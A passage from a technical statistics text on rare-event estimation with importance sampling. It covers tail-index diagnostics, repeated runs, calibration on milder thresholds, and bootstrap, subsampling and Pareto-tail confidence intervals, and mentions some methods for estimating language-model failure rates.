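| 4 | 0.75 | 10,000 | 68% | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 100,000 | 76% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 billion | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

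The diagnostic detects very poor proposals well but is unreliable for those near the threshold. At λ = 4, taking ten times as many draws hardly raises the chance of a warning, because the threshold also rises, from 0.67 to 0.7.

A more cautious tester can presume that k is too high, as Monahan did, and accept a sample only if k-hat is clearly below the threshold. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting a sample at 5% when k is exactly at the threshold, the tester needs a k-hat below 0.38 with 1,000 draws or below 0.54 with 10,000. This rule would also reject many good proposals. At λ = 1.5, where k is 0.33, about a third of runs with 1,000 draws would fail it.

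The noise matters even more for the minimum sample size, because k appears in an exponent. At λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, a k-hat one standard error too low (0.57) gives a minimum of about 200 draws, while one that is one standard error too high (0.93) gives more than 10¹⁴. The developers of the statistical modelling platform Stan give an example with draws from a Student t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, for which k is 0.67 and the formula gives 1,000. With 4,000 draws, k-hat was 0.69 and the estimated minimum was 1,735. With only the first 400 of those draws, k-hat was 0.64 and the estimated minimum was about 560.

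*Post-stratified importance sampling* proposes reducing the noise by using the weights together with the derivatives of the densities p and q. At each draw, these derivatives give an unbiased estimate of the slope of the log density of the weights. The method then chooses the k and scale whose generalised Pareto curve best matches these slopes.

The running example is an ideal case for this method. For a draw with weight w, the estimated slope is −(1 + 1/k)/w, which is exactly the slope of a Pareto distribution with index k. Any two different draws would therefore determine k exactly. In realistic problems the slopes are noisy, and the method requires smooth densities with known derivatives, which rules out many simulators.

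### When the true tail and the observed tail differ

K-hat describes the weights that the tester has observed, so it can be higher or lower than the true tail index, which describes weights far larger than those in any sample. The observed tail is often the better guide for judging a particular sample.

The estimate k-hat can be well above the true k. Vehtari and colleagues used a normal target and a Student t proposal with seven degrees of freedom and the same variance as the target. The weights are bounded in this example, so the true k is negative. They took 10,000 draws and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. In low dimensions k-hat was also negative, but it rose above 0 and then above 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew. This happened because small differences between the two distributions multiplied across dimensions, while the bound on the weights became far larger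 than any weight in the sample.

The estimates deteriorated in line with k-hat. At 128 dimensions, only a few draws had non-negligible weights. At 512 dimensions, the error shrank roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving it took 16 times as many draws rather than the usual four times. This was somewhat faster than the rate implied by k-hat, because the weights did not exactly follow a Pareto distribution, but the errors were already too large for the estimates to be useful. A tester who relied on a proof that the weights are bounded would have trusted these estimates too much.

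Vehtari gives a simpler example in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates*. He took a distribution so heavy-tailed that it has no mean (k = 2) and clipped its values at ±8,000. Clipping makes every moment finite, but only about one draw in 140 reaches the limit. A small sample therefore looks much like one from the original distribution, and its average is about as erratic.

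The opposite case is an infinite variance that does no harm. Suppose X is a standard normal variable, the system fails when X exceeds 4, and the proposal is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. The failure probability μ is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and half of the draws are failures. Writing z for the excess over 4, the weight of a failure is

w = 0.5 e^(−8 − 4z + 1.5z²).

For large z the squared term dominates, and the weights have a tail index of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, the same as at λ = 4, so the variance is infinite. But the weight is 5.3μ at the boundary, falls at first as z increases, and returns to 5.3μ only at z = 8/3, or X = 6.67. About one in 21 million draws from the proposal exceeds that point, and less than one part in two million of the failure probability lies beyond it.

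For any practical sample, the weighted failures therefore lie between 0 and 5.3μ. If we exclude the region beyond X = 6.67, the relative variance is 1.9 per draw, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of 1.4%. Doubling the second moment of Y would require draws beyond X = 12, where fewer than one draw in 10⁵⁷ lands. A tester who rejected this proposal for its infinite variance would discard an accurate estimate.

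k-hat is a correct diagnostic for the estimate of μ when it is computed only on the failures. The failures with the largest weights are draws just above 4, and their weights are spread almost evenly below an upper limit, so k-hat is close to −1. With 10,000 draws, k-hat computed on all the weights is about 1.4, because the proposal covers normal operation badly and some draws below 4 have enormous weights. Those draws are not failures, so their weights do not affect the estimate of μ.

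Because k-hat depends on the observed tail, it cannot measure how far the tail continues. Vehtari and Bockting point out that if a heavy tail ends at an unknown point, the size of the error cannot be determined from k-hat. They cite cross-validation estimates that stayed close to a reference value even though k-hat exceeded 0.7. Their own error estimate cuts off the fitted tail at a plausible maximum, but it uses the same draws as the importance-sampling estimate, and they warn that it can fail for the same reasons.

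K-hat also cannot detect a kind of failure that is missing from the sample, as in Chatterjee and Diaconis's discrete example, where the weights are all equal in nearly every sample. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that artificial cases exist in which a thick tail will probably look thin in a small sample, but they report that they have not observed this in their simulations or applications except with very small samples. Their examples have continuous parameters, however, whereas the routes to failure in Rubino and Tuffin's reliability model are discrete. If a sample from that model misses the rarer route, it has no tail from which to estimate k-hat.

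## What repeated runs reveal and what they miss

The diagnostics so far use a single sample. A tester can also repeat the whole estimation m times with fresh random numbers and compare the results. If an algorithm fits the proposal, the tester has to refit it in each run, because otherwise all the runs share the errors of one fit. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the repeated estimates for an event all come from a proposal learned once, so their spread doesn't include the variation between training runs.

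Each run i gives an estimate μ̂ᵢ and a reported standard error eᵢ. With μ̄ for the average estimate, the variance between runs is

S² = ((μ̂₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ̂ₘ − μ̄)²)/(m − 1),

and the test compares it with the average variance that the runs report:

F = S²/((e₁² + … + eₘ²)/m).

If the estimates are roughly normal and the reported errors are right, F is close to 1, and (m − 1)F approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A larger F means that the reported errors are too small to account for the variation between runs.

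The runs also give a confidence interval, μ̄ ± tS/√m, where t is a quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs m | F exceeds this in 5% of cases | Same limit for the ratio of standard errors | t for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.37 | 1.54 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 2.09 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 2.01 |

The t-interval requires independent runs but does not need a formula for the variance within a run. It is common in randomised quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces independent draws with evenly spread points and randomises them afresh in each run. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) describes an implementation that multiplies the interval's width by a safety factor. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends at least ten runs, based on a study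 of 2,400 test cases. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports that the t-interval clearly fell short of 95% coverage in only three of those cases, all with five runs.

The good coverage of t-intervals in quasi-Monte Carlo does not carry over to heavy-tailed weights. Owen calls the quasi-Monte Carlo setting special because its errors are nearly symmetric, and t-intervals cover well under near-symmetry. Importance-sampling errors are skewed, and splitting the draws into runs does not remove the skewness. At λ = 1.25, the upper bound misses μ in about 6.6% of experiments instead of the nominal 5%, whether the 1,000 draws are split into ten runs of 100 or kept as one run.

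### Errors that a single run leaves out

When a run learns its proposal, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance of μ̂ = average of (variance given the proposal) + variance of (mean given the proposal).

The reported standard error estimates only the variance given one proposal. The variance across repeated runs has a second part, which is how much the estimate's expected value varies between learned proposals. This part is zero if the final draws are fresh and every learned proposal can reach every failure, because the estimate is then unbiased whatever the proposal. It is positive in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), where a learned classifier determines which final draws count as failures. The classifier differs between runs, which shifts the estimate, but the paper's error formula omits this variation.

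Even when the second part is zero, the accuracy of the estimate depends on luck. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, estimated the probability that an exponential variable with rate 1 falls below 0.01, which is about 1%. They used the cross-entropy method, which fits the proposal by maximum likelihood to the failures found so far. Each run learned its proposal from 1,000 ordinary draws, about ten of which hit the event, and then took a million draws for the estimate. Over 100 runs, the variance per draw ranged from 5.34 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.52 × 10⁻⁴. The unluckiest run would therefore have needed 8.5 times as many draws as the luckiest for the same accuracy. (The paper gives the ratio as 12, which does not match its own figures.)

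Bounded relative error, the usual criterion for a good proposal, does not fit this situation, because σ/μ is itself random. Tuffin and Ridder propose three versions for learned proposals:

- Weak probabilistic bounded relative error: for every α below 1 there is a finite K such that, at each level of rarity, σ/μ is at most K with probability above α.
- Strong probabilistic bounded relative error: with probability above α, the same K holds at all levels of rarity at once.
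- Bounded squared relative error in expectation: the average of (σ/μ)² over the learned proposals stays bounded. The chance that the final estimate is off by more than a fraction g of μ is then at most this average divided by g²n.

They prove that the weak version holds if, with probability above α, the learned density at every failure is at least a fixed fraction of a good reference proposal's density there. None of the definitions includes the work of learning the proposal, which in their example grows as the event becomes rarer.

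In the running example, a learned proposal can easily violate even the weak version. Suppose the tester has ten failures from the operating distribution and sets λ to 1 divided by their average excess over 13.8, as the cross-entropy method would. The ideal λ is 1, but with probability 3.2% the fitted λ is 2 or more, which makes the variance infinite. No finite K can therefore hold with probability 97%, however many draws the tester takes afterwards. With 20 training failures, the probability of infinite variance is 0.35%. Capping λ at 1.5 would remove this risk.

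Dependence within a run is another reason to repeat the whole procedure. Subset simulation writes a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, and each stage starts from the most extreme cases of the stage before. A common error formula adds up the squared relative errors of the stages, which assumes they are uncorrelated. With ten stages and a relative error of 10% each, it gives an overall relative error of 32%. The general formula in Breitung's *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) would give 53% if every pair of stages had a correlation of 0.2.

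*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that generates many responses in parallel and, at several checkpoints, copies the promising ones and drops others. Copies share their opening words, so the final responses are not independent and s²/n does not give the variance of the estimate. The correct large-sample formula has separate terms for the generation and the copying at each checkpoint, and these terms depend on unknown probabilities. The variance between complete runs already includes the variation from both steps.

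### Ten runs of the running example

Repeated runs are less helpful when the proposal is fixed and the only problem is heavy-tailed weights, because the runs are then an arbitrary division of mn independent draws. If we divide any given set of draws at random, the between-run variance equals, on average, the pooled sample variance divided by n, so F stays near 1 however heavy the tail.

The table shows a typical set of ten runs at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws each. The largest draws from the ten runs lie at the 5th, 15th, and so on up to the 95th percentile of the distribution of a run's largest draw, and the other draws contribute their expected amounts.

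| Run | Largest draw | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20μ | 0.79μ | 0.04μ |
| 2 | 28μ | 0.82μ | 0.05μ |
| 3 | 35μ | 0.84μ | 0.06μ |
| 4 | 43μ | 0.86μ | 0.07μ |
| 5 | 53μ | 0.88μ | 0.08μ |
| 6 | 65μ | 0.91μ | 0.09μ |
| 7 | 84μ | 0.94μ | 0.11μ |
| 8 | 113μ | 0.98μ | 0.14μ |
| 9 | 174μ | 1.06μ | 0.20μ |
| 10 | 412μ | 1.33μ | 0.43μ |

F is about 0.9, so the test detects no problem, even though the normal intervals of the first four runs lie entirely below μ. The median reported error is more useful here than the average. It is 0.086μ, while the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.16μ, almost twice as large. Either this gap or the tenfold range of the reported errors should make the tester suspicious.

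Eight of the ten estimates are below μ. The estimator is unbiased only because the few runs with very large weights overestimate μ by enough to offset the low estimates. The ten runs average 0.94μ, and their t-interval, from 0.83μ to 1.05μ, contains μ.

A tester might discard run 10 as an outlier. The other nine runs average 0.90μ, and their t-interval, from 0.83μ to 0.96μ, excludes μ. Across repeated sets of ten runs, always discarding the run with the largest weight lowers the expected average of the remaining nine to 0.91μ. Discarding the run with the highest estimate instead lowers it at least as much.

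Taking the median of the runs causes a similar bias. At λ = 4 and n = 1,000, the median estimate is about 0.90μ, and adding runs makes it more precise without reducing the bias. Median-of-means intervals must be wide enough to allow for this bias. The median can be a good choice in quasi-Monte Carlo because, as Pan (2025) proves in *Quasi-Monte Carlo confidence intervals using quantiles of randomized nets*, the errors for a class of smooth functions become symmetric as the sample grows.

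Taking logarithms has the same drawback. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on one problem. The estimates were strongly skewed but their logarithms were nearly normal, so he considers an interval meaningful only on the logarithmic scale. But the average logarithm of a lognormal variable corresponds to its median, which is below its mean. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), 100 runs had a mean of 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, within about one standard error of the true 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a standard deviation of 74% of their mean. If those estimates were lognormal, their median would be 20% below their mean.

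*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives a far more extreme case, using a test function of Breitung's. The system fails if one standard normal variable exceeds 4 or another exceeds 5. The true probability is about 32 in a million, and the second condition accounts for only 0.3 in a million. But early in the search the second direction looks more promising, and 77 of 100 runs followed it and missed the main failure region. The other 23 found the main region and tended to overestimate. The average over all 100 runs was 24 in a million, which implies an average of about 100 in a million for the 23. A tester who took the median, or dropped the 23 high runs as outliers, would report a failure probability about 100 times too low.

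The remedy is to keep every run. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes all 20 runs in its estimates and spreads, and it reports how many runs it used for one comparison that can include only some of them.

### When the runs agree because they all miss the same region

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's runs disagreed strongly enough to make the problem obvious. If each run had been less likely to find the main region, a small set of runs might all have missed it and agreed with one another. If each run finds a region with probability r, m independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᵐ.

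| Chance r that one run finds the region | All 10 runs miss it | All 50 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.001% | 14 |

For small r, the number in the last column is about 3/r, the same rule as for plain runs without a failure. In Rubino and Tuffin's reliability model at ε = 10⁻⁶, a run of 10,000 draws has a 0.8% chance of finding the rarer route. There is therefore a 92% chance that ten runs all miss it, and when they do, their estimates agree on half the true value.

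The running example has a milder form of the problem. At λ = 4, 10% of the failure probability lies in a region that receives an average of one draw across ten runs of 1,000 draws each. There is a 37% chance that none of the ten runs has a draw there.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, measured this effect on a system with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. Failure becomes rarer as z increases. They tested the standard method, with three mixture components, and their own, which adds a heavy-tailed component to the proposal while it searches. They repeated each method 50 times and compared the average with a reference from 100 million plain runs.

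| z | Standard method: error of the average | Standard method: spread between runs | With heavy tail: error of the average | With heavy tail: spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 61% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 15% |

As failures become rarer, the standard method's runs agree more closely but its error grows, because its samples no longer reach the third region. At z = 4.5, the average of its 50 runs differs from the reference by about 30 times the standard error of that average. A tester who picked the method with the smaller spread at z = 4.5 would pick the standard method, even though its error is three times the other method's.

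In some problems, no realistic number of runs would reveal a missed failure region. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider a standard normal variable X, where failure means that X is above γ or below −kγ. They prove that, with a normal proposal centred on γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, while the estimated relative error looks acceptable. With γ = 5 and k = 0.9, the true failure probability is 3.7 in a million, but the estimates settle at 0.29 in a million because a draw from the proposal lands in the lower region with probability 10⁻²¹. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and splitting methods such as subset simulation carry the same risk.

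The effect of missing a failure region depends on the region's share of μ. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that missing a less significant region often does little harm. For a standard class of problems, they show that a proposal covering only the most significant regions meets a probabilistic standard of efficiency. If all the runs miss a region with 1% of the failure probability, the estimate is only 1% too low. But if no run finds the region, the tester cannot determine from the runs whether its share is 1% or 90%.

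A second method with different weaknesses is a better check than more runs of the same one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) computes two estimates of a language model's failure rate from one batch of responses by a version modified to fail more often. One estimate reweights the failures, and the other extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate along a straight line back to the original model. Reweighting can miss failures that the modified model rarely produces, and extrapolation is inaccurate if the true relationship is curved. A gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because both use the same failures.

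### Many short runs or one long run

With a fixed proposal and independent draws, ten runs of 1,000 draws give the same estimate as one run of 10,000. Splitting only makes the interval about 15% wider, because the t quantile for ten runs is 2.26 instead of 1.96.

When the proposal is learned, splitting one long run into several short ones can seriously harm the estimate, because each run has less data to learn from. Suppose the tester in the running example has 50 training failures. If one long run fits λ to all 50, the probability of an infinite variance is below one in 100,000. If ten short runs use five failures each, the probability is 11% per run and 68% that at least one of the ten has an infinite variance. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports a related effect over 100 runs of several adaptive methods, where two of the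 methods gave biased estimates and the bias tended to grow with fewer samples per iteration and with rarer failures.

Restarting helps when a search commits early to one direction. In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's example of this, there is a 93% chance that at least one of ten runs finds the main region. A reasonable compromise is to make each run long enough for the tester to trust its fitted proposal, and to use the budget for about ten such runs. If the budget is too small for this, the tester has to choose between a poor proposal and an unknown between-run error.

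### Calibration on a milder threshold

The most direct way to test a confidence interval is to try it on a problem with a known answer. An analyst can lower the failure threshold until failures are common enough for plain sampling to estimate their probability accurately, then run the complete procedure many times and record how often the interval covers that value and on which side it misses.

In the running example, a threshold of 6.9 gives a failure probability of one in a thousand. About 400,000 plain runs estimate this probability to within 5%, which is precise enough if the intervals are much wider. With 200 repetitions of the procedure, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points near 95%. The coverage result also applies exactly to a threshold of 13.8, because the distribution of Y/μ does not depend on the threshold.

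Few real systems have this property. For Gao and Karniadakis's standard method, the error was 2.4% at z = 3.0 and 24% at z = 4.5. The check at z = 3.0 could not have detected the 2.4% error, since the average of 50 runs had a standard error of about 9%. A tester who repeated the check at 3.5 and 4.0 would have seen the error grow to 15% and then 23%. Calibrating at several thresholds and looking for a trend is therefore safer. Even a flat trend is only indirect evidence, because a new kind of failure may dominate beyond the last threshold that plain sampling can reach.

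*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids this extrapolation in rarity by using artificial events with known probabilities. One such event is the appearance of a given token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's output. At each step of an ordinary run, the model provides the probability that the token comes next. The sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance, or to the end of the run if it never appears, is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. The reference values go as low as 10⁻⁹, with relative standard errors of about 1% for the rarest events. A tester can then check the procedure on events as rare as the real failure, though their structure may be much simpler.

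Mean squared relative error can mislead in any such calibration, because an underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum of squares while an estimate of 100μ adds 9,801. The average can look small until one extreme run appears. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of runs stay within. This measure is much more stable, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs. A tester who needs an upper bound should therefore also count how often the bound falls below the known value.

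## Intervals that correct for the tail or model it

No interval computed from the draws alone can keep its stated coverage for every distribution and still be informative. Bahadur and Savage proved this in 1956, and Müller points out that their result holds even if all moments are finite. The result holds because two distributions can differ only in a value so rare that hardly any sample contains it, yet so large that it changes the mean. A tester who knows an upper limit on the weights can use finite-sample bounds. Otherwise the tester must make an assumption about the shape of the tail, and the available intervals differ mainly in how heavy a tail they allow.

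### Corrections that need a finite variance

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the multiplier of the standard error by enough to cancel the skewness term in Hall's expansion:

U = μ̂ + (z + γ(2z² + 1)/(6√n)) s/√n.

For a 95% bound at λ = 1.25 with 100 draws, the skewness γ is 4.65 and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.14. The formula requires a finite third moment, so λ must be below 1.5.

The tester also has to estimate γ from the sample, which most often lacks the very draws that would show a large skewness. At λ = 1.25, 37% of runs have no draw beyond the point that one in 100 exceeds. The weighted failures in those runs have a skewness of only about 2.0, so the correction is less than half as large as it should be. The skewness of n numbers also cannot exceed about √n, which keeps the multiplier below 2.72 for any data. In the typical bad run at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, μ lies 3.2 reported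 standard errors above the estimate, so no sample skewness could have raised the corrected bound to μ. The corrected bound is 0.94μ, and the normal bound is 0.92μ.

The bootstrap-t makes the correction by simulation. The tester draws n values from the sample with replacement, computes their mean and standard deviation, and forms the statistic

t\* = (mean of the resample − μ̂)/(standard deviation of the resample/√n).

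After a thousand or more repetitions, the 5% quantile of t\* replaces −1.645, so the upper bound is μ̂ minus that quantile times s/√n. If the data are skewed to the right, t\* has a long left tail, which raises the upper bound. A symmetric version uses the absolute value of t\* and extends the interval equally far on both sides.

Müller cites a proof by Bloznelis and Putter that the bootstrap-t has a smaller coverage error than the normal approximation in large samples if the third moment is finite. He also proves that for k between 1/3 and 1/2, the bootstrap-t's error shrinks no faster than the normal approximation's. In that range, the largest draw is occasionally of order √n, which is large enough to make the normal approximation inaccurate. In nearly all samples, however, the largest draw is only of order nᵏ, so the resamples contain no draws of order √n and understate the tail.

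Müller's robust t-test sets aside the eight largest observations and models them with an extreme-value distribution with unknown location, scale and tail index. It treats the average of the rest as normal, with a mean below the true mean by the amount the fitted tail implies. The general version does the same for the eight smallest observations. The interval consists of all candidate means that the test does not reject. The method assumes an approximately generalised Pareto tail with k below 1/2 and needs at least 50 observations. A variant that sets aside four observations works with 25.

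The table compares these methods with the ordinary t-interval in Müller's simulations, again at a nominal 95%. The mixture is the one with 5% lognormal values.

| Data | n | Ordinary t | Symmetric bootstrap-t | Bootstrap-t | Robust t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 0.4 | 50 | 86.4% | 89.4% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Pareto, k = 0.4 | 100 | 88.5% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Pareto, k = 0.4 | 500 | 92.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.9% |
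| Mixture | 50 | 81.2% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| Mixture | 100 | 84.6% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Mixture | 500 | 90.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 96.8% |

For the Pareto data, the bootstrap-t removes roughly half of the undercoverage at n = 100, even though the theory doesn't guarantee a faster rate at this k. The robust test removes all of the undercoverage. Both intervals have the same average length at that sample size, about 40% more than the ordinary one, so the robust test covers more often because its intervals are longer in the samples where extra length is needed to include the true value. On normal data, its interval is about 10% longer than the ordinary one at n = 50 and almost the same length at n = 100.

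The mixture is harder because 7.7% of samples of 50 contain no lognormal value at all. Those samples look like clean normal data.

The effective sample can also be small even when n is large. If a proposal produces failures in 1% of its draws, 5,000 draws contain about 50 non-zero values. Müller uses the same example to explain why he doesn't relax the limits on the tail parameters as n grows.

### Resampling when the variance is infinite

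For k above 1/2, the ordinary bootstrap fails however large the sample is. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the mean converges to a random limit, which differs from one sample to the next, instead of the true sampling distribution. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, attributed the failure to a few extreme values in the sample.

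In the running example at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, a single value can have this effect. Suppose the largest weighted failure is 500μ and the estimate is 1.32μ. A resample omits that draw with probability 37%, includes it once with probability 37%, and includes it more than once otherwise. Each copy adds 0.5μ to the average, so the resampled averages cluster around 0.82μ, 1.32μ, 1.82μ and so on. In a run with no draw beyond z\*, every weighted failure is below 45μ, so each copy adds less than 0.045μ and the averages form one narrow cluster around 0.82μ. Two testers with the same system and proposal would therefore obtain very different bootstrap distributions, and more draws would not make the distributions converge.

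Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow, because the bootstrap distribution is frequently less spread out than the one it should imitate (Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor, 2011). *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild form of the method works with probability one only if the variance is finite.

Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, restore validity by using smaller samples. The tester chooses a size b well below n, takes many subsets of b draws without replacement, and computes for each

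t = (subset mean − μ̂)/(subset standard deviation/√b).

The interval for the full sample uses the quantiles of the values computed on the subsets instead of normal quantiles. Each subset is itself a small sample from the proposal, so many subsets lack large weights, as the full sample may. The method requires k below 1 and a tail in the domain of attraction of a stable law. The subset size b and the full sample size n must both grow, with b/n tending to zero.

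Dividing by the standard deviation makes the method practical because it removes the need to estimate k. The error of the mean shrinks like n^(k − 1), so subsampling the mean alone requires an estimate of k to rescale the results from b to n. In the t-statistic, the numerator and denominator share this rate, so it cancels. The limiting distribution still depends on k, but its quantiles can be estimated from the subsets.

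Choosing b is difficult. If b is close to n, every subset mean is close to μ̂ and the interval is too short. Testers often tune b by checking coverage on bootstrap samples, but Romano and Wolf point out that this check relies on the ordinary bootstrap, so it fails here too. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) note in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that methods based on subsampling give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap. The theory also assumes a fixed n, which doesn't hold when a tester keeps drawing until the interval is narrow enough. *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (2026) addresses that case.

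Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, found that subsampling and the bootstrap with smaller resamples were both quite unreliable except in very large samples. They propose estimating the tail index and asymmetry of the data, then simulating t-statistics from a stable law with those parameters. In their simulations this method worked better, except when k was close to 1 and the distribution was heavily skewed. Weighted failures have no left tail, so their stable limit has the greatest possible skewness. The method is therefore likely to become unreliable for them as k approaches 1.

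### Fitting a Pareto tail to the largest draws

A more direct approach is to estimate the part of μ that the sample is likely to miss. Peng proposed a tail-corrected mean in 2001. It keeps the smaller observations as they are and replaces the M largest by the mean of a Pareto distribution fitted to them. With u for the smallest of those M values, the estimate is

(sum of the n − M smaller values)/n + (M/n) × u/(1 − k-hat),

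where k-hat is the average of ln(Y/u) over the M largest values, known as the Hill estimator. Unlike the ordinary mean, this estimate has a normal limit even when the variance is infinite.

In the typical bad run at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, setting M = 50 gives a k-hat of about 0.69 instead of 0.75. The corrected estimate is about 0.90μ, which halves the shortfall of the raw estimate. Its standard error is about 0.13μ instead of 0.056μ, mostly because of the uncertainty in k-hat. The one-sided 95% bound is about 1.12μ, which covers the true value. However, the running example favors the method because its weights follow a Pareto distribution exactly.

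Two papers on treatment effects weight each person by one over the probability of the treatment that person received, and these weights can be as heavy-tailed as importance weights. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) trims the extreme values, corrects the resulting bias and obtains a normal limit without requiring a finite variance. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) combines a bias correction with subsampling, because subsampling alone does not remove the bias from trimming.

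Peng's 2004 interval applies the Pareto fit to empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988. In Owen's version, the tester takes each candidate mean and finds the probabilities for the observed values that give that mean and make the sample as likely as possible. The tester then divides the sample's likelihood under these probabilities by its likelihood under equal probabilities. The 95% interval contains the candidates for which minus twice the log of this ratio is at most 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The data determine how far the interval extends on each side, so it can extend further above the estimate than below.

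Owen's empirical likelihood interval requires a finite variance and cannot include a mean above the largest observation. Peng assigns separate probabilities only to the smaller observations and uses a Pareto tail for the largest M, so the tail contributes to each candidate mean through its fitted index and scale. He proves that the cut-off of 3.84 remains correct for any k below 1 if the tail approaches a power law fast enough and M grows at a suitable rate.

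The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in the simulations Peng used to test the normal interval. The subsample bootstrap resembles Romano and Wolf's method but draws its small samples with replacement.

| k | Equivalent λ | Empirical likelihood, Fréchet | Empirical likelihood, Burr | Subsample bootstrap, Fréchet | Subsample bootstrap, Burr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 96.8% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
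| 0.33 | 1.5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| 0.45 | 1.83 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.56 | 2.25 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |

At k = 0.67, both methods have coverage close to 95%, compared with 78% for the normal interval. But Peng set M and the subsample size (37 for Fréchet data, 25 for Burr) with a formula that uses the true distribution, which a tester does not know. At k = 0.5, he also tried values from 20 to 60. Empirical likelihood's coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.2%, while the subsample bootstrap's fell from about 99% to 96%. He did not repeat this check for heavier tails, and the simulations do not reach k = 0.75.

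The extra coverage comes mostly from a higher upper end. For Fréchet data with k = 0.56, the true mean is 1.99. Dividing Peng's median end points by this value gives the following nominal 90% intervals:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Subsample bootstrap | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The subsample interval is symmetric, so half its length lies on the side where misses are rare. When the variance was infinite, some of its lower endpoints were negative. The empirical likelihood interval distributes its length better, but Peng reports that its upper endpoint was occasionally very large. This can happen because the factor 1/(1 − k) grows without limit as k approaches 1. Such a bound is useless as a safety claim, but the tester can infer from it that the sample does not support one.

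### Post-stratified importance sampling

The methods so far treat the weighted failures as a list of numbers, but a tester also knows the weight of every draw that did not fail. *Post-stratified importance sampling*, by Yuling Yao and Sergei Tikhonov, uses this information to model both the weights and the failures. The idea comes from opinion polling, where statisticians estimate the average answer within each demographic group and then average over the groups in their true proportions. Here each group consists of draws with the same weight.

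Let m(w) be the share of failures among cases with weight w. Cases with equal weights have the same ratio of p to q, so within such a group the two distributions agree, and m(w) is the same under both. The tester can therefore estimate it from the draws without weighting them. Let g(w) be the density of the weights under the proposal. Under the operating distribution their density is w × g(w), by the definition of the weight. Averaging the failure share over this density gives

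μ = ∫ m(w) w g(w) dw.

Suppose half of the draws have weight 0.5 and 10% of them fail, while the other half have weight 1.5 and 2% of them fail. In operation, the first group makes up 25% of cases and the second 75%, so μ is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

If the tester replaces m with the observed outcomes and gives each observed weight a probability of 1/n, the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling. The new method uses fitted curves instead of these outcomes and probabilities, in four steps.

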